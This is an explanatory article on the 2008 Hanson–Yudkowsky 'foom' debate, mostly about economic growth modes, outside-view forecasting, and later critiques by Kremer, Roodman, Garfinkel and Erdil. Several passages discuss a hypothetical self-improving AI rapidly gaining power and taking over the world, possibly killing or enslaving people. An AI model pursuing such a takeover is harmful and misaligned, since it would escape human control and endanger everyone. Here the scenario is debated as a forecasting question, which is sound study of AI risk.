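# Rival outside views in the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on the intelligence explosion

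## The debate and its terms

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, or "AI-foom debate", was a long exchange of blog posts in 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how suddenly machine intelligence would transform the world. Both expected the transformation to be enormous, but they disagreed about whether a single AI project could pull ahead of everyone else so far and so fast that it could take over. Much of the argument was about history, because they used different past events to judge what such a change would look like. Hanson looked mainly at farming and industry, which sped up the growth of the world economy, while Yudkowsky looked at the origins of life and the human mind.

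Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had also trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had helped found in 2000. They were the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, which Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* describes as a blog on the systemic mistakes humans make and how to correct them.

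The first round began on 20 June 2008, when Hanson posted "Outside View of the Singularity", which forecast the next great economic change from the record of earlier ones. Yudkowsky followed it with a mock-Platonic dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*, about how far a prediction can be extended from one kind of thing to another, such as from sleeping humans to a sleeping cat or to death. On 23 June he first sketched his own position in "Optimization and the Singularity". Hanson replied the same day, and they ended the round there because both were about to travel.

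The main exchange began on 12 November. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that would improve its own tools in private until it could burst out and dominate most industries, and asked what would convince them that the plan could work. The posts continued into December, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and Hanson returned to the subject in a 2014 post, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

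Most people now read the debate in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which MIRI published in 2013. The book is not quite chronological, since the two posts of 23 June come after the opening November posts. It also dates "AI Go Foom", in which Hanson tried to state Yudkowsky's argument, to 10 November. That must be wrong, because the post opens by quoting one that Hanson published on 18 November. The right date is almost certainly 19 November, which differs by only one digit.

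### Predicting from similar cases

A student who is asked when she will hand in her thesis will probably list the chapters she still has to write, allow a week or two for each, and add up the time. This is the inside view, which predicts a case by reasoning about its own parts and causes. She could instead ask how long other students took from the same point. This is the outside view, which predicts a case from the results of similar past cases without modelling its details. The other students' theses are her reference class, the set of past cases she compares with her own to predict it.

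The distinction between inside and outside views comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In 1979 they also named the planning fallacy, people's habit of trusting their own schedule while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Hanson knew this work years before the debate and shared a summary of it with a futurist mailing list in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005).

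The example of the student is real. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Ontario who were finishing their honours theses, and asked each to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had predicted. The interviewer also asked when they would submit if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Fewer than half finished by the date they gave, which was 48.6 days away on average. The averages exclude four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real overrun was worse.

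Students who predicted that they would take longer generally did, with a high correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Their inside-view predictions were therefore roughly right about the order in which students would finish, but much too low overall. In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues told people to connect their own relevant past experiences with their predictions, and the optimism disappeared. *Backward planning* reviews later studies by other researchers that found the same bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

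The thesis studies are good evidence for the outside view on problems where past cases are plentiful and easy to identify, as they are for university theses. Buehler and colleagues note that people fail to use past experiences partly because it is hard to decide which ones are similar. They also note that people explain the past away, which is at least as relevant to the debate. An academic who never finishes the weekend's work may blame a visit from the in-laws, then take home just as much the next weekend because they are away. Anyone who wants to dismiss a precedent can find some way in which the present case differs. Sometimes it really is different, but the thesis studies don't show how to tell when.

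Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for ordinary projects. His essay *Planning Fallacy* advises planners to ask how long similar projects have taken, ignore what is special about their own, and believe the answer even though it will seem far too long. He limits this advice to projects that are broadly similar to a class of earlier ones. Much of his unresolved disagreement with Hanson was about whether the arrival of machine intelligence meets that condition.

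### Intelligence explosion and local takeoff

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that feeds on itself. The British statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than itself, which could design a better one again. When Hanson seemed to treat the idea as Yudkowsky's, Yudkowsky said that Good had suggested it and that numerous AI researchers believed something similar.

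Later improvements may be harder to find than earlier ones, so Good's loop explodes only if the machine's ability grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each improvement doubles the machine's ability to find the next, but the next is three times as hard to find. Each round then takes one and a half times as long as the one before, and progress slows. But suppose the next is only one and a half times as hard to find. Each round then takes three quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third a little under seven, and any number of rounds fits within four years, unless the machine reaches a physical limit. A modest change in these invented numbers makes the difference between a slowdown and an explosion, and nobody in 2008 had measured the real ones.

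The loop can also extend beyond one machine. Engineers across the world could use better machines to build better machines, sell them to one another and speed up together. In a local takeoff, which both men called "foom", the explosion happens within one project, which goes from weak to dominant before others can catch up. Speed and locality are separate matters, and confusing them makes it easy to misread Hanson. He thought that after the next great transition the world economy might double every week to every month, a more extreme forecast than most at the time. But he doubted that one small team, or one machine, would make the jump alone.

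Hanson's summary in "AI Go Foom" gives the simplest version of the case for a local takeoff. A machine can rewrite all of its own code and redesign its hardware, whereas people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. A mind that works on improving itself gets better at doing so as it gets smarter. It should therefore grow faster than a human brain, and whatever grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts. If the advantage is large enough, a single computer could go from below human intelligence to able to take over the world within a few days. Hanson asked whether this summary was close enough to deserve a reply. Yudkowsky, who said he was writing in a hurry, answered with a different formulation based on the history of optimization, by which he meant finding rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones.

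The book can mislead readers about the word "singularity", which both men often used in the original posts. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hanson used it for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends that is followed by rapid change, so there had already been several. Yudkowsky usually meant the intelligence explosion, which had not happened. The book often replaces the word with "transition" or "intelligence explosion", depending on the sentence. For example, "Optimization and the Singularity" became "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, a post of 20 November, Yudkowsky originally mocked the thought "I expect this Singularity to resemble past Singularities"; the printed version has "Transition" and "Transitions". MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, does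 disclose "minor updates, corrections, and additional citations" on its web page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*.

The change sometimes matters. In that same post, Yudkowsky complained that using the one word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI very nearly settled the argument in advance. The book keeps this complaint but changes the sentence that provoked it. Hanson had called humans, farming and industry "the previous major singularities", and the book replaces "singularities" with "transitions". Someone who reads only the book may well wonder what Yudkowsky was objecting to.

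### What they agreed on, and the size of the gap

On 18 November, in "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed the points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. Machine intelligence would be a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk, and was well worth thinking about now. It would more likely than not appear within a century, although progress so far did not strongly suggest that it would appear in the next few decades. Some people should be working on how to make it "friendly". Mathematics and deep insight could be powerful compared with trend-fitting and crude analogies. Long-term historical trends gave some indication of the future, but not a strong one. The same day, Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his own series of historical jumps would not continue roughly as before.

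They also agreed that there were two feasible routes. In the first, which Hanson called hand-coding, programmers could write an AI directly, using a few big insights and many small ones. In the second, whole-brain emulation, engineers could build a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think as the original did. Hanson expected emulation to come first, in about two to six decades, while Yudkowsky expected hand-coding to come first. Hanson considered this a modest disagreement.

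Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put this chance at under 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. People usually repeat these figures, but the second was only Hanson's guess at Yudkowsky's opinion. A reader commented that the gap was a little anticlimactic, but would be more significant if Yudkowsky's figure were more like 70%. Yudkowsky replied that his figure for the next century was more than 70%, and Hanson agreed that this made the disagreement substantial.

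The 1% and 70% figures may not refer to the same event. Hanson told another commenter that he had conditional probabilities in mind, which would make his 1% the chance of a sudden takeoff given that hand-coded AI arrives. In December he described it as the chance of a single AI suddenly taking over the world and killing or enslaving everyone. That is a narrower event, since an AI could in principle take over and behave well. These differences don't explain the gap between the two figures, but they make any calculation that combines them unreliable. Hanson said more than once that even a 1% risk of this kind was serious.

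Hanson traced the difference to the concepts each man relied on. His own came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky had developed his himself, and few others had yet adopted them. The concepts led to different lists of precedents. Hanson's list, with his approximate dates, is from the June post that Yudkowsky later quoted in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. Yudkowsky's list is from his posts of June and November.

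| | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Main precedents | Animal brains (600 million years ago), humans (2 million), farming (10,000), industry (200) | The first replicator, which began natural selection; human brains |
| Lesser precedents | None listed | Cells, DNA and sex; writing and science |
| What puts an event on the list | Growth suddenly became faster and stayed faster | The process that finds good designs itself changed |

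Both lists include humans, for different reasons. Only Hanson's includes farming and industry, and Yudkowsky said outright that farming set too low a standard.

Yudkowsky also denied that his list was an outside view. He told Hanson that he would compare the coming change only with the dawn of life, and that he meant the comparison to show how large an event to expect, not to supply a pattern to extend. Self-improving AI was "a new thing under the Sun", and for new things he recommended what he called the weak inside view, which is causal reasoning that yields only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support is lopsided. Still, he had relied on history somewhat more than this implies. In June, after explaining how natural selection and then human brains had changed the pace of events on Earth, and what a machine that could rewrite itself might do to that pace, he had conceded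 that all of it was "still mere analogic reasoning".

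## Hanson's precedents: farming, industry and the growth rate of the world economy

Hanson's list of precedents grew out of fitting curves to economic history, ten years before the debate. On 5 June 1998 he told a mailing list, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), that the history of the world economy looked like a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which output grows at a roughly steady exponential rate. He added that, if history was a guide, a faster mode might begin within about 50 years, and the economy would then double in between one month and four years. He gave the details in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised in 2000. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he was the first to study economic output, rather than population, over so long a span.

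Hanson used the series in June 2008 in *Outside View of Singularity*, the post that opened the debate. He wrote that growth had been steady between the four transitions in the series (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and had jumped at each one with little warning. He expected the next jump to take a few years at most.

### How the growth modes come out of the data

Direct estimates of world output cover only the last century or two. For earlier periods, Hanson relied on the economic historian Brad DeLong, who estimated output from population. Before the Second World War, world population grew faster when income per head was higher, and the relation was roughly linear. An estimate published at Equitable Growth associates each extra percentage point of yearly population growth with about 1,165 dollars more income per head. If the same relation held in earlier centuries, one can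 estimate income per head from population growth and multiply it by population to get output. Since most people in history lived close to subsistence, the early output estimates mostly reflect population.

The recent figures include a correction for new goods, which makes growth since 1800 look faster. DeLong (1998) estimated that about three-quarters of world spending went on things that did not exist in 1800, and he adjusted for this in a way he called somewhat arbitrary.

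Hanson changed only the prehistoric figures. He used populations of about 10,000 at 2 million BC and half a million at 750,000 BC, which gave him 54 data points in all. Those two are the only ones before 10,000 BC, so they represent nearly the whole hunting era. The genetic study behind them could not rule out exponential growth over that time, which is much weaker than showing that it happened.

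Hanson then looked for a curve to fit the points, and the simplest he tried was a sum of exponentials. In such a sum every growth mode is present from the start, with its own size and doubling time, but a fast mode that starts small can have little effect on the total for a long time. Suppose farming starts as a thousandth of the economy and doubles every 860 years, while hunting doubles every 230,000. After ten doublings, or 8,600 years, farming has caught up and hunting has barely grown. The growth rate of the whole economy then approaches farming's. Hanson chose the sizes and doubling times that minimized the squared errors in the logarithms, so a miss by a factor of two counted the same in 5000 BC as in 1950.

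The sum needed four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Three of them were easy to name: hunting, farming and industry. Hanson found the 58-year term, which dominated from 1730 to 1903, hard to interpret. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum makes each transition too sharp. So he tried a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, which allows a transition to be sudden or gradual:

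$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

Here *x* and *y* are the sizes of the old mode and the new one. The combined growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by $x^a$ and $y^a$. The weight shifts to the bigger mode quickly when *a* is large and very slowly when *a* is close to zero. In the best fit, *a* was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson thought this made sense, because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

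This second model needs only three terms but has as many adjustable numbers as the first. It fits slightly better, and Hanson preferred it. The table gives its results, with each speed-up calculated from the doubling times.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | Unknown | About 16 |
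| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 145-fold | More than 9.2 |

In this model the industrial revolution is still going on, which explains the date of 2020 and the 6.3-year doubling time in the last row, although industry had plainly arrived before 2020 and the world economy of 2000 was doubling in about 15 years. The year 2020 is the halfway point, when growth is the average of the farming and industrial rates, or a doubling every 12.5 years, and the 6.3-year rate comes later.

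The first row describes the growth of animal brains, estimated from fossils. The fossils suggest that the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years and that brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million, so the largest brain doubled every 34 million years. Hanson conceded that this was not directly comparable with output. The 150-fold speed-up for hunting is therefore the doubling time of a brain divided by the doubling time of a population, and only the other two speed-ups compare the same kind of quantity.

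Hanson describes the record as a sequence of growth modes, but other researchers have fitted it with a single accelerating curve. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* pointed out that Hanson's paper, like most of this literature, does not systematically address how to measure how well a model fits the data.

### From past speed-ups to a week or a month

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next speed-up will be about as large as the earlier ones. He used round numbers for these in his IEEE Spectrum article. Over about 2 million years of hunting, the population rose from 10,000 to 4 million, which is between eight and nine doublings, or one roughly every quarter of a million years. The farming economy doubled every 900 years, about 250 times as fast. The industrial economy came to double every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming. Hanson concluded that if the next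 mode is faster by a factor in the same range, the economy would soon double in a week to a month.

Fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months, which does not quite match Hanson's range. He probably started from the 6.3 years of his earlier model, which does give his range of nine days to five and a half weeks, although the article does not show the calculation. In the paper, he had divided 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups in the table and got 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, which he called a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

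The forecast is less precise than it looks, because it depends on whether the model treats industry as one jump or two. In the four-term sum, the industrial revolution becomes two smaller jumps, of about fifteenfold and fourfold. The next doubling time could then be about three weeks, five weeks, a year or four years, depending on which earlier jump it resembles. The wide range that Hanson announced in 1998 presumably came from a fit of this kind. Even a doubling time of a year would be an enormous change, so the general forecast of much faster growth still holds.

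To estimate when the next transition would come, Hanson counted doublings of the economy instead of years. He reasoned that a new growth mode might not be able to start until the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy might make more attempts at finding one. In either case, transitions would tend to come after similar amounts of growth, however long that growth took.

Hanson counted in 2008 that the economy had doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and already ten times under industry, so by that measure the next transition was overdue. The corresponding dates in the paper were 1976 and 1996, both already past when he revised it. Only the era of animal brains, with 16 doublings, gave a later date, 2072 in the paper and around 2075 in the article. Counting only the growth of the dominant mode itself gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

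Here too Hanson relied on the earlier model without saying so. At a steady 15 years per doubling, going from ten doublings to 16 would take until about 2098. Reaching 16 by 2075 requires growth to keep accelerating, as it does in the CES model. Yet in the same article Hanson cited Angus Maddison's figures for world output, which show fairly steady growth from 1950 to 2003 and little sign of recent acceleration.

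Hanson tested the models by refitting them without data after 1900. The four-term sum then predicted that output would grow 35-fold between 1900 and 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The CES model, his favourite, predicted only 22-fold growth because it placed the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. However, its estimate of the final doubling time, 6.4 years, was nearly the same as before. Hanson concluded that the method estimated growth rates better than dates.

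This is a fair test of whether the curves can follow a transition that has already begun, but the forecast for the next mode requires that the speed-up factors repeat. Hanson's round numbers allow a rough check of that assumption, though only a single trial. Someone in 1600 who knew only that farming had made growth 250 times as fast would have divided 900 years by 250 and predicted a new doubling time of 3.6 years. The actual figure was 15 years, so the prediction was wrong by a factor of about four, but it was far closer than a forecast that the doubling time would stay at 900 years.

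Hanson estimates the length of the next transition from the same comparison. Each earlier transition took less time than the previous economy took to double. Farming took over in a few millennia, while the hunting economy had doubled every quarter of a million years. Industry took over in a few centuries, while the farming economy had doubled every 900 years. The next transition should then take less than 15 years, the doubling time of the industrial economy. If it were as gradual as the industrial revolution, in proportion to the growth rates involved, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal fluctuations. Within two more years it might grow a millionfold, which requires 20 doublings and would take about a year at two or three weeks per doubling.

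The new growth mode would arrive with almost no warning. In Hanson's example, it first has a noticeable effect in 2041, a date he picked only for illustration. That year it raises the growth rate by 6%, for instance from 5% a year to 5.3%, which most people would attribute to a good year. By 2047, if growth met no limits, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

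### Why farming counts and fire does not

Hanson left fire, writing and computers off the list because, as far as he could tell, none of them changed the growth rate of the whole economy. They may well have been necessary for the growth that occurred, but in his scheme steady growth already includes thousands of innovations, some of them very large. An invention that only helps sustain the growth rate is part of an existing growth mode.

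Hanson explained this by diminishing returns. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them improves the tractor only a little. An industry has more parts than a tractor, and the world economy has more than any industry, so its growth should be the smoothest of all. From 1950 to 2003, a period of enormous technical change, he found no short-term acceleration in world output that anyone could attribute to a particular technology.

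Hanson had made a stricter version of the argument in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), where he reasoned that growth depends on the return from the worst investment still considered worth making. A technology that makes some good projects even better does little for growth, because investors compete to start those projects sooner and use up the extra profit. To speed up the whole economy, a technology has to improve nearly every kind of project, including the mediocre ones. Bottlenecks make this harder. Making electricity free to produce would have only a minor short-term effect, because consumers pay mostly for its transport. The price of computers was falling very fast, but the cost of training people who understood both computers and the work computers were meant to help with was not.

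At that point he thought it unlikely that any single technology could quickly push the economy into very fast growth. All new technologies combined might do so in about 150 years, judging by the historical rise in the share of income that people save. He dated that paper 30 March 1998. Just over two months later, he told the mailing list that growth modes suggested a transition within about 50 years. The two methods are different enough that neither refutes the other, but the century between their estimates is a reason not to be very confident in either date.

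By 2008 Hanson thought that machines able to replace human workers might pass his own test. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and much of the rest pays for labour indirectly, so such machines would affect almost everything. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the capital costs of manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of the American economy.

The test is much easier to apply in hindsight. Farming is on the list because growth sped up as it spread, which nobody watching the first farmers could have measured. Hanson did look for earlier signs. He noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, roughly the rate the industrial economy later reached, although the world economy in 1750 still took around a century to double. Computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades, might be a similar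 sign of the next mode. But he also observed that processes growing faster than the economy almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them. A fast-growing sector is therefore poor evidence by itself that a new mode is on the way.

### The intelligence drug and the unconditional estimate

Yudkowsky objected that the forecast was the same whatever the next innovation was. The series predicts an economy that doubles about once a month whether the innovation is a drug that makes people mildly more intelligent or an AI that can improve its own design. These two inventions ought to have very different effects, so the method must leave out something that matters a great deal.

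Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional. He had forecast the next growth mode without assuming what would cause it, so the estimate did not change from one cause to another.

This is right as a point about probability. The Waterloo students' average time to finish a thesis is the figure to use when one knows nothing else about a student, so it is reasonable that the figure is the same for a student with a full draft and a student with a blank page. The drug is also a less awkward example than it seems. A mild drug might well raise output without starting a new growth mode. It would then belong with fire and writing among the innovations that Hanson left out, and the projection would not apply to it.

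But Hanson and Yudkowsky were discussing a specific innovation, machine intelligence, which both expected and which Hanson thought was the most likely cause of the next jump. Once the cause is known, an average over all possible causes is only a starting point, and we still have to decide how far this cause should move the estimate. The series helps little with that, because two speed-ups, or three if brains count, are too few to show how the size of a jump depends on the kind of innovation behind it.

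Hanson also had an argument specific to machine intelligence, which did not require machines to become smarter than people. In the IEEE Spectrum article he pointed out that factories could produce machine workers much faster than parents and schools can produce human ones, and that this alone could double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of such workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing. A faster-growing economy would also use more computers and spend more on developing them, so computers would improve faster.

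This is itself an inside view. It strengthens Hanson's position by giving a separate reason to find much faster growth plausible, but it does not specifically support a doubling time of one month. In the growth paper, Hanson had written that formal models of computers replacing human labour indicated doubling times of "a year or so, or even much less".

Yudkowsky also pressed Hanson on how much confidence a pattern like this deserved. In November 2008 he remarked that house prices had risen for a long time and then fallen, without even a great change in the underlying causes. He asked how surprised Hanson would be if the next exponential was too fast, too slow or not an exponential at all. In reply, Hanson put the probability of a break in the series at a quarter to a half. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he adds that a failure would be only "one or two bits of surprise" for him. One bit is the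 surprise of a coin landing heads, and two bits is the surprise of two coins both landing heads.

That is a modest claim, more modest than some of his published wording. The *Spectrum* article opens with Hanson expecting a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He later admitted that the printed version was a bit too bold and posted the sentence from his last draft, in which such a change only "may" come and is "just as dramatic". In the abstract of a later version of the growth paper, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. After the debate, in *Foom Debate, Again*, he described the past transitions as a "useful if weak" prior, meaning a starting estimate to adjust as better evidence comes in.

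Hanson gave the series a chance of a quarter to a half of breaking, but he was far more confident that a local takeoff would not happen, giving it a chance of under 1%. If a local takeoff would count as a break in the series, these figures imply that its chance, given a break, is below 4% if the chance of a break is a quarter, and below 2% if it is a half. The growth record cannot support that estimate, because it is no longer a guide once the series has broken. His confidence therefore had to rest mostly on his other claim about the past transitions, that their gains had spread more and more widely among rivals.

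## Whether the growth record shows separate modes

Hanson got his forecast by dividing the present doubling time by the size of past jumps in the growth rate. This makes sense only if the growth rate stayed roughly steady for long periods and then jumped. Other researchers read the same record as a single acceleration that has gone on for at least ten thousand years. If they are right, there are no jumps to measure, because farming and industry are parts of the same curve.

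### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) made the best-known case for smooth acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. An invention takes the same resources to make however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will therefore improve its technology twice as fast. Kremer combined this with the Malthusian assumption that when technology improves, population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. A larger population then produces more inventions, which support a still larger population, so the growth rate of population should be proportional to population itself.

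Economists call growth of this kind hyperbolic. A more general form of the equation is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a\,y^{1+b}$$

where *y* is population or output, and *a* and *b* are constants. Dividing both sides by *y* shows that the growth rate is $a\,y^b$. When *b* is zero, the growth rate is always *a*, and the economy doubles at regular intervals, as it does within one of Hanson's modes. When *b* is above zero, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and the economy becomes infinite at a definite date. To see why, collect the terms in *y* on one side and integrate from the starting size $y_0$:

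$$\int_{y_0}^{y} u^{-(1+b)}\,du = a\,t \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = \left(y_0^{-b} - a\,b\,t\right)^{-1/b}$$

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero when $t = 1/(b \cdot a\,y_0^b)$. Since *y* is the bracket raised to a negative power, *y* becomes infinite at that point. The time left is one divided by the product of *b* and the current growth rate.

Counting doublings gives the same result without calculus. If *b* is 1, as in Kremer's simplest model, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that 25, so any number of doublings fit within 200 years. This is the same feedback loop Good described, with the whole human population in place of the machine.

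A finite chain of exponentials never becomes infinite. Its doubling time stays roughly constant, near 900 years for example, until a faster mode takes over. On a graph against the size of the economy, the growth rate would rise in steps under Hanson's modes and steadily under Kremer's loop.

An early draft of Hanson's growth paper reported an average error of 1.8% for his four exponentials, 1.7% for the CES version and 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. The better fit is not decisive, because the four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. The extra numbers would improve the fit even if history was a smooth acceleration with random bumps. Fitting a curve to dates also puts the hyperbola at a disadvantage, because a bad century early on delays everything that comes after it.

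Kremer avoided the second problem by predicting growth in each period from the population at its start. He used 37 periods, beginning in 1 million BC. His estimate of *b* was 1.03, or 1.22 when he left out the two most recent periods, in which population growth had begun to level off. These results are the main evidence for a ramp, but his work also leaves room for one step. He found no break at 1800 in the full series but could find one if he ended the series at 1960, and he thought it plausible that research had become more productive around the time of the industrial revolution.

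Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on dates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas nearly cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed technology faster. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. The Tasmanians lacked even boomerangs and stone tools with handles, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculated that if technology and land area were unrelated, the chance of the regions ranking in the same order on both was 1 in 120.

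This is good support for the loop, though there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. Population probably mattered to growth, but this evidence doesn't show that it outweighed everything else enough to make the world's growth rate rise smoothly.

### Roodman's model and the surprises since 1820

David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) is the most careful test of smooth acceleration. Roodman, who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calculated world output by multiplying estimates of world population and income per head. His preferred series runs from 10,000 BC to 2019. He dropped DeLong's method of guessing early incomes from population growth, because DeLong had derived the link between the two from a period when incomes were already rising above subsistence.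 He also dropped the correction for new goods since 1800, arguing that goods had improved in the thousand years before 1800 too.

Roodman treated history as one path among many that could have happened. In his model, output at every moment follows an equation like Kremer's, with added terms for depreciation and a random shock. The shock changes the size of the economy, and later growth starts from the new size. For example, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, which would also delay everything that depends on the wheel.

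Roodman estimated *b* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This is about half of Kremer's value but far above zero, so output in the fitted model still becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. When he started the series in 1 million BC, the date was 2041, or 2060 if he also used yearly figures after 1950. DeLong's output series, which ends in 2000, gave 2022, while Roodman's own series up to the same year gave 2031. Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite, since the Earth receives a limited amount of usable energy. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that output might shoot up or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy took off and then crashed to zero.

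Roodman's model fits the record well in some ways. When he ran the fitted model forward many times from 10,000 BC, actual output mostly stayed near the middle of the simulated range. But when he used it to predict each observation from the one before, the errors came in runs. Output was increasingly high relative to the predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and from 1960 onwards each observation fell lower in its predicted range than the last. Random shocks should not produce such runs. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman added that when he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. That is a mild surprise, but he concluded that "growth accelerations may be best seen as episodic".

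The recent slowdown matters more for the date. Without the random shocks, an economy with a *b* of 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047 must already be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. The real economy had just taken 19 years to double, so it had grown by less than 4% a year. The 2047 date therefore comes from a curve that the world economy had already fallen well below.

Hanson's preferred model also needs growth to keep accelerating, so the slowdown is a poor reason to choose it over Roodman's. The slowdown fits best with a simple series of steps in which the industrial mode has already reached full speed, but that version is a poor fit for the centuries of gradual acceleration after 1500.

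### How much anyone knows about early growth

Whether growth accelerated smoothly or in separate modes depends mostly on what happened before 1500, and the data for that period are very bad. Ben Garfinkel, who wrote the 2020 post that Roodman was commenting on, found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seemed to go back to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book from decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological series that use radiocarbon dates to track population, and the better-grounded series were, if anything, weakly at odds with smooth acceleration. When he fitted the growth equation to population up to 1700, *b* could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth.

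Garfinkel concluded that a single transition around the industrial revolution explained the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration, partly because growth seemed to have had different causes in different eras. Human evolution may have driven much of the growth among foragers. Farming economies grew by clearing land and breeding better crops and animals, while industrial economies had fossil fuels and organized research. He doubted that one equation with fixed constants could describe growth in all these eras.

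The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a long list of causes suggests smooth growth, because unless something makes the causes change together, their separate effects will tend to blur into a gradual rise. He agreed, however, that the early data were too noisy to settle much, and illustrated this with a calculation. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same method gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier 10,000 years, which is not absurd. The conclusion that growth accelerated between the first farmers and Columbus may therefore depend on whether one estimate of the Roman-era population is right to within a factor of two.

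Garfinkel was criticizing the idea that growth accelerated smoothly, but Hanson's separate growth modes rely on the same kind of data, which is weakest for the earliest mode, hunting. Roodman found problems with both of Hanson's figures for that era. The first, 10,000 people around 2 million BC, is an estimate of the breeding population from which modern humans descend, and many more people may have been alive. The second, half a million around 750,000 BC, comes from a paper by Kenneth Weiss that multiplies an inhabited area by a population density, but those numbers multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman asked about this, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake.

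The older figures that Hanson had rejected as speculation imply that the number of hunters doubled roughly every 200,000 years, which is close to his estimate of 224,000. So his doubling time may be about right. But both sets of figures are guesses, and neither has enough data points to distinguish steady growth from a million years of booms and crashes with the same start and end.

### Two transitions

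Even if the modes are real, only two have been completed, or three counting animal brains. In 2022 the forecaster Ege Erdil used the two completed modes, hunting and farming, to estimate the probability of another transition. He assumed that each doubling carries the same unknown chance of ending the mode, and estimated that chance from Hanson's counts of doublings for those two modes and the roughly ten doublings of industry so far. This gave a 14% probability of a transition within the next two doublings, or about 40 years.

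Erdil used the result to criticize forecasts of transformative AI by the middle of the century. Raising the probability from 14% to 50%, he reasoned, requires evidence that is six times as likely if a transition is near as if it is not. He thought AI progress as of March 2022 was much weaker evidence than that. There is far more evidence now, so that judgement is out of date, but the method does not depend on it.

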